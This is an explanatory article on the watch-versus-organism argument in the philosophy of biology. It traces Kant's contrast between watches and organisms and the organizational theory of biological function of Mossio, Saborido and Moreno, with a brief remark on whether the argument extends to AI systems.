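# The watch-versus-organism argument: why artifacts are said to lack intrinsic function

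## What does the argument claim?

The watch-versus-organism argument is a line of reasoning in the philosophy of biology about why the parts of living things have purposes of their own and the parts of machines do not. A wheel in a watch turns so that the hands move at the right rate, and a heart contracts so that blood circulates. The wheel's turning helps the watch's owner tell the time but does nothing for the wheel, which exists because a watchmaker cut it. The heart's pumping carries oxygen and nutrients to every tissue, including the heart's own muscle, and so keeps alive the body that grew the heart and maintains it. Immanuel Kant drew this contrast in 1790, and from around 2000 several philosophers of biology rebuilt it as a theory of function.

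Defenders of the watch-versus-organism argument oppose the view that organisms are machines, which is much older than Kant. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, traces it back to the Greek physician Hippocrates, who likened the human body to a water clock, which tells the time by a balanced flow of water. The comparison is appealing because a water clock's container, reservoir and markings each have their own job, as do the body's organs. In the seventeenth century René Descartes went further and claimed that organisms were machines, only far more intricate than any that people could build. Defenders of the argument accept that organisms are like machines but deny that they are machines.

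### Function, effect and malfunction

Philosophers of biology use the word *function* for what a part is for, as opposed to everything else it does. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) argues that unless purposes really explain something, pumping is just one more thing a heart does, like thumping. Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions* gives a similar example from the brain. Neurons transmit electrical signals and produce heat, but only the signaling strikes us as their function.

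Usefulness does not mark the difference either, since a nose can hold up glasses without that being what noses are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports that philosophers commonly expect a theory of function to explain something, to distinguish functions from lucky uses like this one, and to allow for malfunction.

A part's function seems to explain why the part is there. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* compares windshield wipers with the heart. Manufacturers put wipers on cars because wipers clear water. This pattern of explanation is harder to apply to a heart, because an effect cannot produce its own cause. As 1000-Word Philosophy observes, an embryo's heart develops before there is any blood for it to pump, so its pumping cannot have helped to bring it into existence. Wipers avoid this problem because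 someone intended them to clear water before fitting them, but a biologist who does without a designer cannot appeal to such an intention.

Anything with a function can malfunction, as Holt puts it, because a part with a purpose can serve that purpose well or badly. A watch that loses ten minutes a day is a bad watch, whereas a river that dries up is not a bad river. The standard for the watch comes from people, who wanted to know the time. A heart that pumps too weakly also falls short of a standard, but it would do so even if nobody had ever wanted hearts to pump. A theory of biological function has to explain where that standard comes from.

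### Three accounts of function

On the selected-effects account, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favored earlier parts of its kind. Hearts exist now because ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, not by thumping. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop this view, which is still the mainstream one. Because function depends on history on this account, a heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping and is therefore malfunctioning.

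On the causal-role account, which Robert Cummins set out in 1975, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The account explains how a system does what it does but does not address why the part exists. It applies to machines as well as bodies. An engine's pistons, for example, contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. Cummins rejects the demand for an analysis of malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on his view, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its dividing wall lacks the function of doing so.

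On the organizational account, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn produces and maintains the part. A system is self-maintaining if its activity helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist, though it may still depend on its surroundings. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) made the account precise in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* by setting three conditions that a part must meet. Pumping is the heart's function because circulation helps keep the organism going, and the organism produces and maintains the heart. This does not require backward causation, since today's pumping helps keep the heart in existence tomorrow.

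The causal-role account treats a watch's wheel and an organism's heart alike, because each contributes to a capacity of something larger. The selected-effects account distinguishes them by their histories, at least where the selection in question is natural selection. Only the organizational account requires a part's own system to produce and maintain it for the part to have a function, and the watch-versus-organism argument takes its main premise from this requirement.

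### Intrinsic and derived function

An *intrinsic function* is one that a part has because of the organization of its own system, and not because a maker or user gives it that function. A *derived function* is one that a thing has because someone designs, uses or keeps it for a purpose. Many authors call derived functions extrinsic. (Millikan uses "derived proper function" differently, to cover capacities that arise within a single lifetime, such as the grasp of a new concept.) Pumping is an intrinsic function of the heart, and moving the hands is a derived function of a watch's wheel.

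One way to distinguish machines from organisms is to ask who benefits from their workings. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues that a machine's parts are good for the machine, which is good for its maker or user, whereas an organism's parts are good for the organism, and the chain ends there. In an example he takes from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in McLaughlin's air conditioner circulates cooling fluid to help the machine perform, which is good for McLaughlin. Nicholson concludes that a machine has a function as a whole, whereas an organism normally has none and only its parts do. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, put the contrast in terms of goals. They argue that a knife's goal is not to maintain itself, whereas a living system's goal is the same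 thing as its own existence.

Asking only who benefits can mislead, because organisms also serve outsiders. Holt mentions guide dogs and crops. A guide dog has the derived function of leading its owner, and Nicholson treats such functions as additional ones that human users confer on an organism. The dog's heart keeps its intrinsic function because the dog's body still makes and maintains it. The wheel therefore lacks an intrinsic function because it has no system of its own that makes and maintains it, not because it serves somebody else.

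Defenders of the argument deny only that an artifact's function is intrinsic. They agree that a watch's wheel has a function, that it can malfunction, and that a watchmaker can truthfully say what it is for. They can also accept that some machines behave as if they were pursuing a goal. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed that goal-directed behavior, in animals and machines alike, was simply "purpose controlled by feed-back". A thermostat fits that description because it detects a departure from a set temperature and acts to reduce it. An ordinary mechanical watch does not, since it cannot detect that it is running slow. Yet the parts of both have derived functions, because people built both and use both. Whether a machine behaves as if it had a goal is therefore a separate question from whether its function is its own, and the argument directly addresses only the second.

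### The argument in four steps

The argument can now be set out as follows.

1. A part has an intrinsic function only if it belongs to a system that produces and maintains that part.
2. A watch does not produce or maintain its parts; people do.
3. So the parts of a watch have only derived functions.
4. The same holds of any machine in the same position, including AI systems.

Step 1 contains the theory, which makes it necessary, but not sufficient, for a part's function that the system produces and maintains the part. The body produces and maintains the heart, for example, but that alone does not make the heart's thumping a function. The requirement of production and maintenance comes from the question of why a part is there. Pumping can explain why the heart is there without appeal to anything outside the organism, because the pumping supports the body and the body supports the heart. Turning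 explains why a watch's wheel is there only because a watchmaker wanted something that turned. Since the organization of the watch does not account for the wheel's presence, it cannot give the wheel its function.

Step 2 is a factual claim about watches, and one can accept it while granting that watches are organized. Nicholson grants that machines and organisms both turn energy into work, have parts that differ in structure from the whole, and have parts that operate together toward an end. The parts of a watch even exist for the sake of one another, but they do not make one another. They exist before the whole, so a watchmaker can lay every wheel on the bench before there is a watch. When a wheel wears out, someone outside the watch has to recognize the fault and replace the wheel, whereas an organism does this kind of work itself.

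Step 3 contains two claims. The first, that the parts of a watch have no intrinsic functions, follows strictly from steps 1 and 2. The second, that these parts have derived functions, also depends on the undisputed fact that people design and use watches.

Because of the words "in the same position", the generalization in step 4 covers a machine only to the extent that people, and not the machine, produce and maintain its parts. Philosophers who share the theory in step 1 differ in how confidently they make this generalization. Nicholson asserts the contrast for machines as a class. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues left artifacts for a later inquiry and hoped for a single theory that would cover the functions of both artifacts and biological traits. They also left open whether a non-living system could meet their conditions, while noting that all the known cases were alive. Mossio and Bich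 think it highly unlikely that the required kind of organization exists outside biology, but they say they would have to concede the point if someone found it there.

Step 4 covers AI systems as machines. A trained AI system is a neural network whose numerical settings, called weights, have been fixed by a training process, together with the software and hardware that run it. The argument groups it with the watch because people build the chips, set up the training and replace the hardware that fails. Whether that description is complete depends on facts about AI systems, which the theory of function does not supply.

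### Which step an objection attacks

Anyone who thinks function rests on something other than self-maintenance rejects step 1. They include supporters of the selected-effects and causal-role accounts, and critics who argue from within biology that the organizational account gets the functions of some organs or cells wrong. If they are right, the watch may still differ from the organism, but for a different reason.

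Critics challenge step 2 in two ways. Some question how much it proves that people, rather than the watch, produce and maintain the wheel, since many organisms also rely on others to stay alive. This objection also raises the question of what "maintains" means in step 1. Other critics treat the watch and the people who make and mend it as one system, and ask whether that larger system produces and maintains the wheel.

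A critic can also accept both premises but reject the "only" in step 3, on the ground that a derived function is as real as any other and its origin matters less than defenders of the argument suppose. Objections based on self-repairing or self-copying machines apply to step 4 rather than to the claim about the watch, since what is true of the watch may not be true of these machines. Disputes over trained AI systems also concern step 4, unless a critic identifies an AI system's functions by selection or by causal role, in which case the disagreement is again about step 1.

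## What did Kant say about the watch?

Defenders of the watch-versus-organism argument take their central contrast from one paragraph of Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). The second half of the book deals with teleology, the explanation of things by what they are for. Kant discusses the watch there, in section 65 (5:374 in the standard German edition), after spending two sections working out what it would take for something in nature to have a purpose.

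Kant's term for such a thing is *Naturzweck*. Paul Guyer and Eric Matthews translate it as "natural end" in their edition of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (2000), while Werner Pluhar translates it as "natural purpose" in his edition of the *Critique of Judgment* (1987). The two phrases mean the same thing. "Natural purpose" is clearer in modern English, but quotations from Guyer and Matthews use "end".

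### The clock before Kant

By 1790 the clock had served as a model of the organism for more than a century. McLaughlin (1990), in *Kant's Critique of Teleology in Biological Explanation*, describes the "mechanical philosophy" of the later seventeenth century, which held that an animal's behavior follows from the properties and arrangement of its parts, just as the movement of a clock's hands follows from its wheels, balances and weights. For Descartes and his successors, the open question was how these animal machines got their structure. Descartes told an interviewer that he could hardly explain an animal's functions without also explaining how the animal formed.

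The usual answer was a divine watchmaker. The laws of motion would let particles combine in countless ways, so God must have chosen the combinations that live. Robert Boyle, the English natural philosopher, believed that God had guided the first motions of matter to contrive "those curious and elaborate engines, the bodies of living creatures". From the 1670s many scholars also held the theory of preformation, according to which God had created the germs of all future organisms in a single act. Each germ was thought to contain a miniature organism, with later generations packed inside the reproductive organs of earlier ones. On this theory an animal's purposes, like a watch's, came from its maker's plan, and the maker had finished his work before there was anything for natural science to study. A need for repair would have counted against the maker's skill, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote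 that anyone who thought God worked miracles to supply the needs of nature had a low opinion of his wisdom and power.

People who compared animals to clocks had trouble explaining reproduction. A joke usually credited to the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle has it that a male and a female dog, left together, will in time produce a third little machine, whereas two watches never will. Preformationists could answer that the puppies had existed all along. Regrowth was harder to explain. Around 1740 Abraham Trembly drew attention to the freshwater polyp, a small animal that survives being cut in two because the head grows a new tail and the tail a new head. A clock that loses a gear stops and cannot make a new one.

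McLaughlin argues that the polyp would have remained a curiosity if naturalists had not already begun to think of an organism as a system that reproduces itself. John Locke took a step in this direction in 1694, when he asked what makes an oak the same oak over time. He answered that an oak, unlike a lump of matter, stays the same while its particles change, because its parts remain organized to take in nourishment and make wood, bark and leaves. The French naturalist Buffon later used the single word "reproduction" for nourishment, growth and the production of offspring.

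Kant followed these debates for decades. In 1755 he expected people to understand the origin of the solar system before they understood how a single weed or worm is produced. By the early 1760s he thought it absurd to regard the first plant or animal as an incidental result of the universal laws of nature. Others had already noticed that organisms make themselves and clocks do not, and in 1790 Kant asked what this difference has to do with purpose.

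### Being useful to something else

In section 63 Kant sets aside the purposes that things seem to have for other things. Pine trees grow best in sandy soil, and an ancient sea left sandy tracts behind when it withdrew. Kant asks whether nature laid down the sand for the sake of the pines. He calls this kind of fitness relative or outer purposiveness. He thinks it proves very little, because the sand is there for the pines only if nature aims at the pines themselves, and nobody can find that out by observing nature.

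Kant illustrates the point with the Arctic. Snow protects seeds from frost and lets people travel by sled, reindeer pull the sleds, and the sea supplies driftwood for houses and oily animals for fuel. Everything seems to fit together for the benefit of the inhabitants, yet "one does not see why human beings have to live there at all". Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, identifies the principle behind the example. To judge that one thing is for another is to claim that the benefit helps explain why the thing is there. The snow and sea currents have sufficient natural causes whether or not anyone benefits, so the benefit does not help explain them.

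Inner purposiveness, by contrast, belongs to a thing considered by itself. A watch's usefulness to its owner is outer purposiveness, like the usefulness of a horse for riding or an ox for plowing, which Kant also mentions.

### The tree

Section 64 opens with a man who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country. He will conclude that somebody drew it, because the odds against the sea, the wind or passing animals producing such a figure seem to him infinitely great. The hexagon therefore has a purpose, but it is a product of art, in the old sense that covers any human skill. Kant asks how something could be both a product of nature and a purpose. His provisional answer is that it must be "cause and effect of itself", which he explains with a tree.

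A tree produces other trees of its kind. Each is the effect of earlier trees and the cause of later ones, so the species keeps itself in existence. A tree also produces itself as an individual, by growing. Kant insists that growth is more than an increase in size, because the tree first turns the material it absorbs into matter of its own kind. He adds that no human art could rebuild a plant from the elements obtained by taking it apart. The parts of a tree also preserve one another. The tree produces its leaves, but the leaves also keep the tree alive, and it dies if it loses them repeatedly. A bud from one tree will even grow on the branch of another, so one can think of every twig as a separate tree that lives on the rest like a parasite.

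This example does not require the tree to be independent of its surroundings. Kant says plainly that the tree gets its raw material from nature outside it. The tree's own contribution is to separate and recombine that material.

Kant ends the section with healing. If an injured plant or animal loses a part that neighboring parts need, other parts can make up for the loss, and when growth goes wrong, parts can form in new ways that keep the creature alive. Kant ranks these abilities among the most wonderful properties of organized creatures, but says he mentions them "only in passing".

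### Two conditions on a natural purpose

Kant concedes in section 65 that "cause and effect of itself" is a loose expression, and he replaces it with two conditions. His difficulty is that causes normally run one way, while purposes appear to run both ways. A house brings in rent, for example, and the rent is the reason for building the house. This case isn't mysterious, because the thought of the rent came before the house and the money came after it.

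The first condition is that a thing's parts are possible, in their existence and their form, only through their relation to the whole. This condition concerns having a purpose at all, and a watch satisfies it. Kreines uses the spring to explain how. Given its metal and shape, the spring moves as it does because of ordinary physical laws. But a spring could just as well squeak, or break when wound. The watch contains a spring with these properties, and not some other piece of metal, because of the job the spring has to do in the whole watch.

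Kant's second condition for a natural purpose excludes the watch. The parts must combine into a whole "by being reciprocally the cause and effect of their form", without an outside rational being putting them together according to an idea. Each part must be an organ that produces the other parts. Existing for the sake of the others is not enough, since the parts of a tool or a machine do that too. Only a thing that meets both conditions, which Kant calls "an organized and self-organizing being", counts as a natural purpose.

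As Kreines points out, the two conditions seem to conflict. The first makes the parts depend on the whole, and the second makes the whole depend on the parts. A watch avoids the conflict because the whole comes first as an idea in the watchmaker's head. Kant rules this out for an organism, since an organism that came from such an idea would be a product of art. The idea of the whole may serve only as "a ground for the cognition" of the organism's unity, meaning that it helps an observer understand how the parts belong together. This limit is the starting point for the restriction Kant later places on the whole theory.

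### The watch, claim by claim

In the next paragraph, Kant grants that one part of a watch is an instrument for moving another, but says that "one wheel is not the efficient cause for the production of the other". An efficient cause is something that brings a thing about, and a wheel drives the next wheel without having made it. Kant adds that one part is there "for the sake of the other but not because of it". A leaf, however, is there both for the sake of the stem and because of it.

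From this he concludes that the producing cause of the watch and its form lies not in the nature of its matter but "outside of it, in a being that can act in accordance with an ..." of the whole. This is the first general fault Kant finds with the watch. The remaining differences follow from it, and he introduces them with "thus" and "hence".

Kant says that one wheel of a watch does not produce another, and "even less does one watch produce another" by organizing other matter, because the power to produce a watch lies outside it. He treats this as a fact about watches, though William Paley imagined a watch that could produce another in 1802.

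Kant discusses repair last. A watch "cannot by itself replace parts that have been taken from it", make good the defects of its original construction by adding parts, or "somehow repair itself when it has fallen into disorder". He says we can expect organized nature to do all of these things. He is again drawing a consequence, since the watch would have to produce a wheel to replace a lost one, and nothing in a watch produces wheels. The inability to repair itself is therefore one sign of what the watch lacks.

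Kant does not mention people repairing the watch. The only person in his paragraph is the being who produced it according to an idea of the whole. A watch that ran perfectly for a century without anyone having to open it would fail Kant's second condition just as a broken one does, because its wheels would still not have produced one another.

Kant's "hence" holds for the replacement of parts, which requires production, but it is less secure for some other repairs. A machine can also fall into disorder because its parts have shifted, and a device might push them back into place without making anything. Kant has not shown that no machine could do this, but his argument does not depend on it. His second condition concerns the production of parts, and a machine that only readjusted itself would still not meet it.

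### Motive power and formative power

Kant then generalizes the contrast. An organized being is "not a mere machine", because a machine "has only a motive power", while an organized being also has a formative power. Motive power is the capacity to move things and pass movement on. The watch's spring turns one wheel, which turns another, but the wheels only change position. Formative power is the capacity to organize matter that was not organized before. A tree makes wood and leaves out of material from the soil and air, and the new wood and leaves help to organize further material. Kant therefore calls the power self-propagating and denies that the capacity for movement alone can explain it.

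The word "mere" leaves room for mechanisms inside organisms. In section 66 Kant allows that some parts of an animal's body, such as skin, hair and bones, might form by merely mechanical laws. But he says that whatever supplies the right material, shapes it and puts it in its proper place must still be judged in terms of purposes.

Formative power is Kant's name for something he calls inscrutable, not an explanation of how organisms work. He rejects a comparison with human art because it puts the artist outside the thing, whereas an organism organizes itself. He thinks a comparison with life is a little better but also fails, because it would require either crediting bare matter with life, which contradicts the nature of matter, or attaching a soul to it. The soul would then need an already organized body to work with, or would have to build the body itself, as a craftsman does, in which case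 the body would no longer be a product of nature. Kant concludes that the organization of nature is "not analogous with any causality that we know".

The German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach took a similar view of his *Bildungstrieb*, or formative drive. McLaughlin quotes him as saying that the word, like "gravity", only names a force whose constant effect we know from experience and whose cause remains hidden. Kant mentions Blumenbach later in the book.

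In a footnote, Kant uses organisms as an analogy for a political state. A great people had recently transformed itself into a state, and he thought "organization" was an apt word for its institutions, because each member of such a whole should be an end as well as a means. He adds that this kind of connection is found more in idea than in reality.

### A guide for judgment

After claiming in Section 65 that organisms are natural purposes, Kant adds that the concept of a natural purpose is not "constitutive" but can be "regulative". We use a constitutive concept to determine what an object is like, and a regulative one to direct our own inquiry into it. He assigns the concept of a natural purpose to the reflecting power of judgment, which we use when we have a particular case and are still looking for the concept or law that fits it. In determining judgment we already have the law and apply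 it to the case.

Section 66 gives the guiding principle that in an organized product of nature "everything is an end and reciprocally a means", so that nothing in it is in vain. Anatomists follow this principle when they ask what each part of a plant or animal is for. Kant thinks they could no more give it up than the principle that nothing happens by chance, since without it they would have no guideline for observing organisms. Yet he adds that the purpose may lie only in the idea of the person who judges and "never in any efficient cause". An anatomist who assumes that a newly discovered gland has a purpose is following a rule that anatomy needs, but on Kant's view she has not thereby discovered that the gland is there because of what it does.

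### How strong is the restriction?

Scholars agree that Kant restricts the concept of a natural purpose but disagree about how severe the restriction is. On Kreines's reading, one of the strictest, Kant holds that we can neither know that organisms are natural purposes nor legitimately explain them by their purposes. Kreines takes the definition of a natural purpose to require that a thing's parts really are there because of their functions. Organisms seem to us to meet this requirement, but on his reading we cannot find out whether they do. Many other readers take the definition to require only that the parts *seem to us* to be there because of their functions, in which case organisms plainly qualify.

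On Kreines's reconstruction, Kant reasons that what a part does in the finished whole cannot have brought the part into that whole. Yet the definition requires the part's function to explain its presence, and it concerns a single system, not a line of ancestors. Only a prior idea of the whole, in the mind of a designer, could then explain the part's presence, and we have no knowledge of such a mind. Kant therefore says that in using the concept "one does not know whether one is judging about something or nothing". Kreines acknowledges that supporters of the selected-effects account escape this conclusion by bringing in ancestors, but he notes that their analysis of function differs from Kant's and is disputed.

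The concept is still useful on this reading. If we mistook an unfamiliar device for a natural substance, we might settle for a law that things of this sort behave in this way. If we took it for a device, we would open it up and ask what its parts contribute. According to Kreines, judging organisms by their purposes similarly leads us to look for mechanical explanations in smaller and smaller parts. Those explanations, if we ever completed them, would not mention purposes.

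One sentence near the end of section 65 seems to conflict with Kreines's reading. Kant writes that organized beings "provide objective reality for the concept of an end" of nature, as though they were genuine instances of it. But the sentence is about what we must *think* of them, namely that they are possible only as ends of nature, and we may have to think this without knowing whether it is true.

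McLaughlin emphasizes method. In his later paper, *Mechanical Explanation in the "Critique of the Teleological Power of Judgment"*, he argues that the idea of the whole is a real cause of a machine, because somebody had the idea and acted on it. For an organism, the idea is only a sign by which we recognize a natural purpose. He thinks that for Kant, scientific explanation accounts for a whole by its parts, so we cannot accept a whole that really determines its own parts. We can only treat organisms as if they were machines built to a plan, while knowing that no plan produced them. The biologist then has to describe the organism as a whole and explain it from its parts. On this reading, the watch passage identifies a difference between machines and organisms that biologists cannot ignore when they describe organisms, even though they keep using the machine as a model when they explain them.

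McLaughlin discusses Hannah Ginsborg's objection that machines can't be explained by their parts alone either, since the properties of springs and wheels are not enough to account for the production of a watch. He accepts this but replies that the reasons differ for machines and organisms. A watchmaker accounts for what the parts of a watch leave unexplained, and people who act on ideas are a familiar sort of cause. Organisms seem to involve a kind of causation unlike any we know. McLaughlin is less confident about Kant's larger position, and concludes that Kant lacks the resources to show that the rule of explaining wholes by their parts is binding on us yet does not determine what the objects themselves are like.

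The most recent and most ambitious of these readings is Teufel's *Kant and Teleology* (2025). Teufel agrees that judgments about natural purposes have no basis in experience, but he denies that this makes them useful fictions or optional aids to research, because a principle can be binding even if it governs only our judging and not the objects we judge. He traces these judgments to an assumption that he thinks Kant finds in all knowledge of nature, that the world is ordered in a way that concepts can capture. Normally we make this assumption without noticing. When we meet an organism, he argues, our ordinary ways of determining an object fall short, and we become aware of the assumption as a sense that the thing originated in a concept. Section 66 offers him some support, since Kant says there that the principle's necessity cannot rest on experience alone and must have some ground prior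 to it.

Teufel admits that Kant says next to nothing about how the general assumption leads to judgments about particular organisms, so this link in the account is largely Teufel's own reconstruction. He also has to explain why we make such judgments about trees and not rocks. He answers that no independently observable property marks out the right objects, though he thinks it no coincidence that our judgments match the patterns biologists study. This answer fits poorly with the watch passage, where Kant lists differences that anyone can check, such as whether one part produces another, and presents them as the reason a watch is not a natural purpose. Kreines's reading fits sections 63 to 66 better, because it explains why Kant refuses to treat mere usefulness as evidence of purpose and why a watch satisfies the first condition.

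Kant did not show, on any of these readings, that the parts of organisms have intrinsic functions. He observed that the parts of a tree produce and preserve one another and that the wheels of a watch do not. Anyone who wants to make intrinsic function a scientific notion, as Mossio, Saborido and Moreno do, needs that observation to establish something about organisms themselves, but Kant held that it could only guide our study of them. Kreines concludes that Kant's analysis is incompatible with contemporary defenses of functional explanation in biology.

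## How did Mossio, Saborido and Moreno turn the contrast into a theory of function?

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno made the organizational account of function precise in 2009 without mentioning Kant or a watch. They began with a dispute among philosophers about function and with the physics of systems, such as candle flames, that help to keep themselves going. They mentioned Kant in a paper published a year later. The version of the theory that most resembles his contrast, between wheels that move one another and organs that make one another, came later still.

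### What was missing from the older theories

Mossio and colleagues objected to both main rival accounts. The selected-effects account, they argued, separates a part's function from what the part does in the body that has it now. If pumping is the heart's function because ancestral hearts pumped, then a biologist who states the function is describing those ancestral hearts rather than anything this heart does for this body. They call this defect "epiphenomenalism", a term from Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard. The causal-role account describes the present system, but it applies too widely. Countless molecules in a hurricane jointly produce a large ordered pattern, which seems to be enough for a causal-role analysis, yet we don't say that the parts of a hurricane have functions.

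Other philosophers had already tried to base function on self-maintenance. In *La dimensión teleológica del concepto de función biológica desde la perspectiva organizacional*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2010) explain where they think these attempts went wrong. Gerhard Schlosser (1998) and Peter McLaughlin (2001) tied a part's function to an effect that leads to the part's own reproduction. But a cancer cell's multiplying produces more cancer cells, yet it is not a function. This objection is fairer to Schlosser than to McLaughlin, who also required the effect to be good for the whole system. Christensen and Bickhard instead tied function to what a part does to maintain the whole. That excludes the cancer cell, but it gives no reason to deny functions to the parts of something as simple as a flame.

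### The candle flame

A candle flame is a chemical reaction that takes on a shape, and the shape helps keep the reaction going. The flame keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapor burns, vaporizes more wax, and makes the surrounding air rise, so that fresh oxygen comes in and waste gases leave.

Physicists call systems of this kind dissipative structures, which exist only while energy and matter flow through them. Another example is the pattern that forms in a liquid heated from below. Past a certain temperature, billions of molecules start to circulate together in hexagonal cells, and a molecule's cell determines whether it travels clockwise or counterclockwise.

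Mossio and colleagues therefore count the flame as a self-maintaining system. It needs a candle, air and usually somebody to light it, but given these, it helps keep itself burning.

They draw two notions from this circle. One is a way of explaining a process by what it does. Wax vapor goes on burning at the tip of a candle partly because the burning produces the flame that vaporizes the wax. The other is a standard. The flame must keep vaporizing wax or it will go out, and nobody outside the flame chose this standard, whereas a person sets a thermostat's target. Mossio and Bich point out that the feedback theory of goals cannot account for this difference. It defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism holds some quantity, whether a designer picked that range or the system would perish outside it.

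A candle flame therefore has something like a goal, which is its own continuation. But Mossio and colleagues deny that its parts have functions, because its many kinds of molecules all contribute in the same way, by sustaining one overall pattern. Heating, vaporizing and drawing in air are different jobs, but the flame as a whole does all three, and no separate part of it specializes in any of them. The wick is a separate part of the candle with a special job, but the flame did not make it.

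The flame lacks differentiation. A differentiated system produces distinct parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways, so chemical variety alone is not enough. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno imagine a molecule that speeds up the production of copies of itself. However complicated the molecule is, a collection of such copies does only one thing for its own upkeep, and it makes no sense to speak of functions there. The case changes if some of the molecules start to produce a second kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the collection and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The system then makes two kinds of component that help it in different ways, and each of them can have a function.

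### The three conditions

With closure and differentiation in hand, Mossio and colleagues state their definition. In 2009 they used "closure" for the circle just described, in which a system's activity helps to sustain the processes that generate it. A trait has a function if and only if it is subject to closure in a differentiated self-maintaining system. For a trait T in a system S with organization O, this comes down to three conditions:

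- C1: T contributes to the maintenance of O.
- C2: O exerts some of the constraints under which T comes into being and stays in being.
- C3: S is organizationally differentiated.

C1 runs from the part to the whole, and C2 runs back from the whole to the part. C3 excludes the flame.

The heart meets all three conditions. It satisfies C1 because circulation carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and keeps the body's temperature and acidity stable. It satisfies C2 because the body grows the heart and keeps its tissue alive. The body need not do this unaided, since C2 requires only *some* of the constraints to come from the organism. The heart satisfies C3 because the body also produces lungs, kidneys and other parts that help keep it alive in different ways.

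A part can meet C1 even if the organism would survive without it. The eyes have a function, for example, although people can live without sight. Mossio and colleagues handle such cases with the idea of a regime of self-maintenance, one of the ways a member of a given class can organize itself and stay alive. A sighted person relies on vision to find food and move around. Someone who loses their sight has to do these things in other ways, and so shifts to another regime. The eyes are indispensable to the first regime but not to human life, whereas every regime open to a human being requires the heart. The same idea allows a part to have more than one function, which matters when a regime includes tools and other people.

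Oxygen meets C1, since an animal dies without it, but fails C2, since the animal does not make it. Mossio and colleagues call such things *useful* rather than functional, and they put food and gravity in the same class. Oxygen's usefulness to an animal does not explain why there is any oxygen, even though we can say what it is for in the animal and there can be too little of it. The classification depends on which system we consider. Plants produce oxygen, so it might count as functional in a larger system of plants and animals, provided that this system maintained itself in the required way. Mossio and Bich say they have no objection in principle to the idea of ecosystems that maintain themselves in this way.

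A heart that pumps too weakly meets C2 and C3 but fails C1, because it no longer contributes as it should. Read literally, the conditions imply that it has no function and so cannot be malfunctioning. Mossio and colleagues avoid this result by defining functions for types of trait within classes of systems. Pumping is the function of human hearts, so a human heart that pumps too weakly is malfunctioning. The heart's thumping also fails C1, but it is a side effect rather than a malfunction because it does not stop the heart from pumping.

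The wheel of a watch meets none of the three conditions. It fails C1, which concerns maintenance, because it helps the watch to run, and running unwinds the spring and wears down the bearings rather than maintaining the watch. It fails C2 because the watch did not cut the wheel and does not renew it. The watch fails C3 because differentiation requires a system to produce its different parts itself, so having parts with different jobs is not enough. The wheel is useful to the person who wears the watch, but it is not useful *to the watch* in the technical sense that applies to oxygen, because a watch is not a self-maintaining system.

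| Case | C1 | C2 | C3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heart, pumping | yes | yes | yes | function |
| Heart too weak to pump properly | no | yes | yes | malfunction |
| Heart's thumping | no | yes | yes | side effect |
| Oxygen in an animal | yes | no | yes | useful, not functional |
| Hot gas in a flame | yes | yes | no | no function |
| Wheel in a watch | no | no | no | no function in the watch's own organization |

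### The endnote on artifacts

The last row of the table applies the 2009 conditions to an artifact, a case that Mossio and colleagues left for later work. Their only suggestion about how artifacts differ from organs is in endnote xi.

The endnote to the discussion of C2 proposes that the relation between an organization and what it produces *could* provide a criterion for telling biological traits from artifacts. An organism's ongoing organization produces and maintains its traits. Artifacts also come from a self-maintaining organization, but they "do not depend on it for their ongoing maintenance".

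In the endnote, Mossio and colleagues compare the artifact with the living organization that made it, namely people, whereas Kant compared the wheel with the other parts of the watch and found that they did not produce it. For example, people produce a spoon, but it will still be there next year if everyone ignores it, while a liver cut off from its body will decay within days. The criterion fits many other artifacts badly, such as machines that need constant upkeep. The endnote also omits the claim that an artifact's function comes from its makers and users, on which the watch-versus-organism argument relies.

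### Kant and the knife

Saborido and colleagues mention Kant twice. Early in the paper, they credit him with observing that living things are organized as if they had an end of their own. Later, in a note, they call his analysis of teleological judgments an important antecedent of the organizational approach and quote section 65 of the third *Critique*. In that passage, Kant requires each part of a natural purpose to be an organ that produces the others, which no instrument of art can be. The quotation ends just before he discusses the watch. Saborido and colleagues make only one remark about artifacts, near the end, and say they lack the space to develop it. They suggest that an artifact may contribute to the upkeep of a larger system that includes its users.

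The contrast between organisms and artifacts becomes central in Mossio and Bich's paper, published online in 2014 and in print in 2017. They credit Kant with first explicitly linking purpose to an organism's capacity to organize itself, and say his account makes it straightforward to divide systems into three classes. Physical systems have no purposes, artifacts have purposes that come from a designer or user, and organisms have a purpose that comes from themselves.

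A rock, a knife and a cat illustrate the division. Nothing about a rock needs to be explained by what it is for. A knife is for cutting, which partly explains why it exists, since someone designed it for that use. But cutting doesn't help keep the knife in existence, and in time makes it blunt. A cat's breathing, digesting and hunting do keep the cat in existence. Mossio and Bich's slogan is that biological systems "are what they do".

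Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, add that the knife and the cat both exist partly because of their effects. There are knives because knives cut. But cutting helps keep knives in existence only through someone who wants things cut and therefore makes or keeps a knife, whereas the cat's effects sustain it through processes within the cat itself. This explains both claims in the watch-versus-organism argument, that an artifact really has a function and that the function is not its own.

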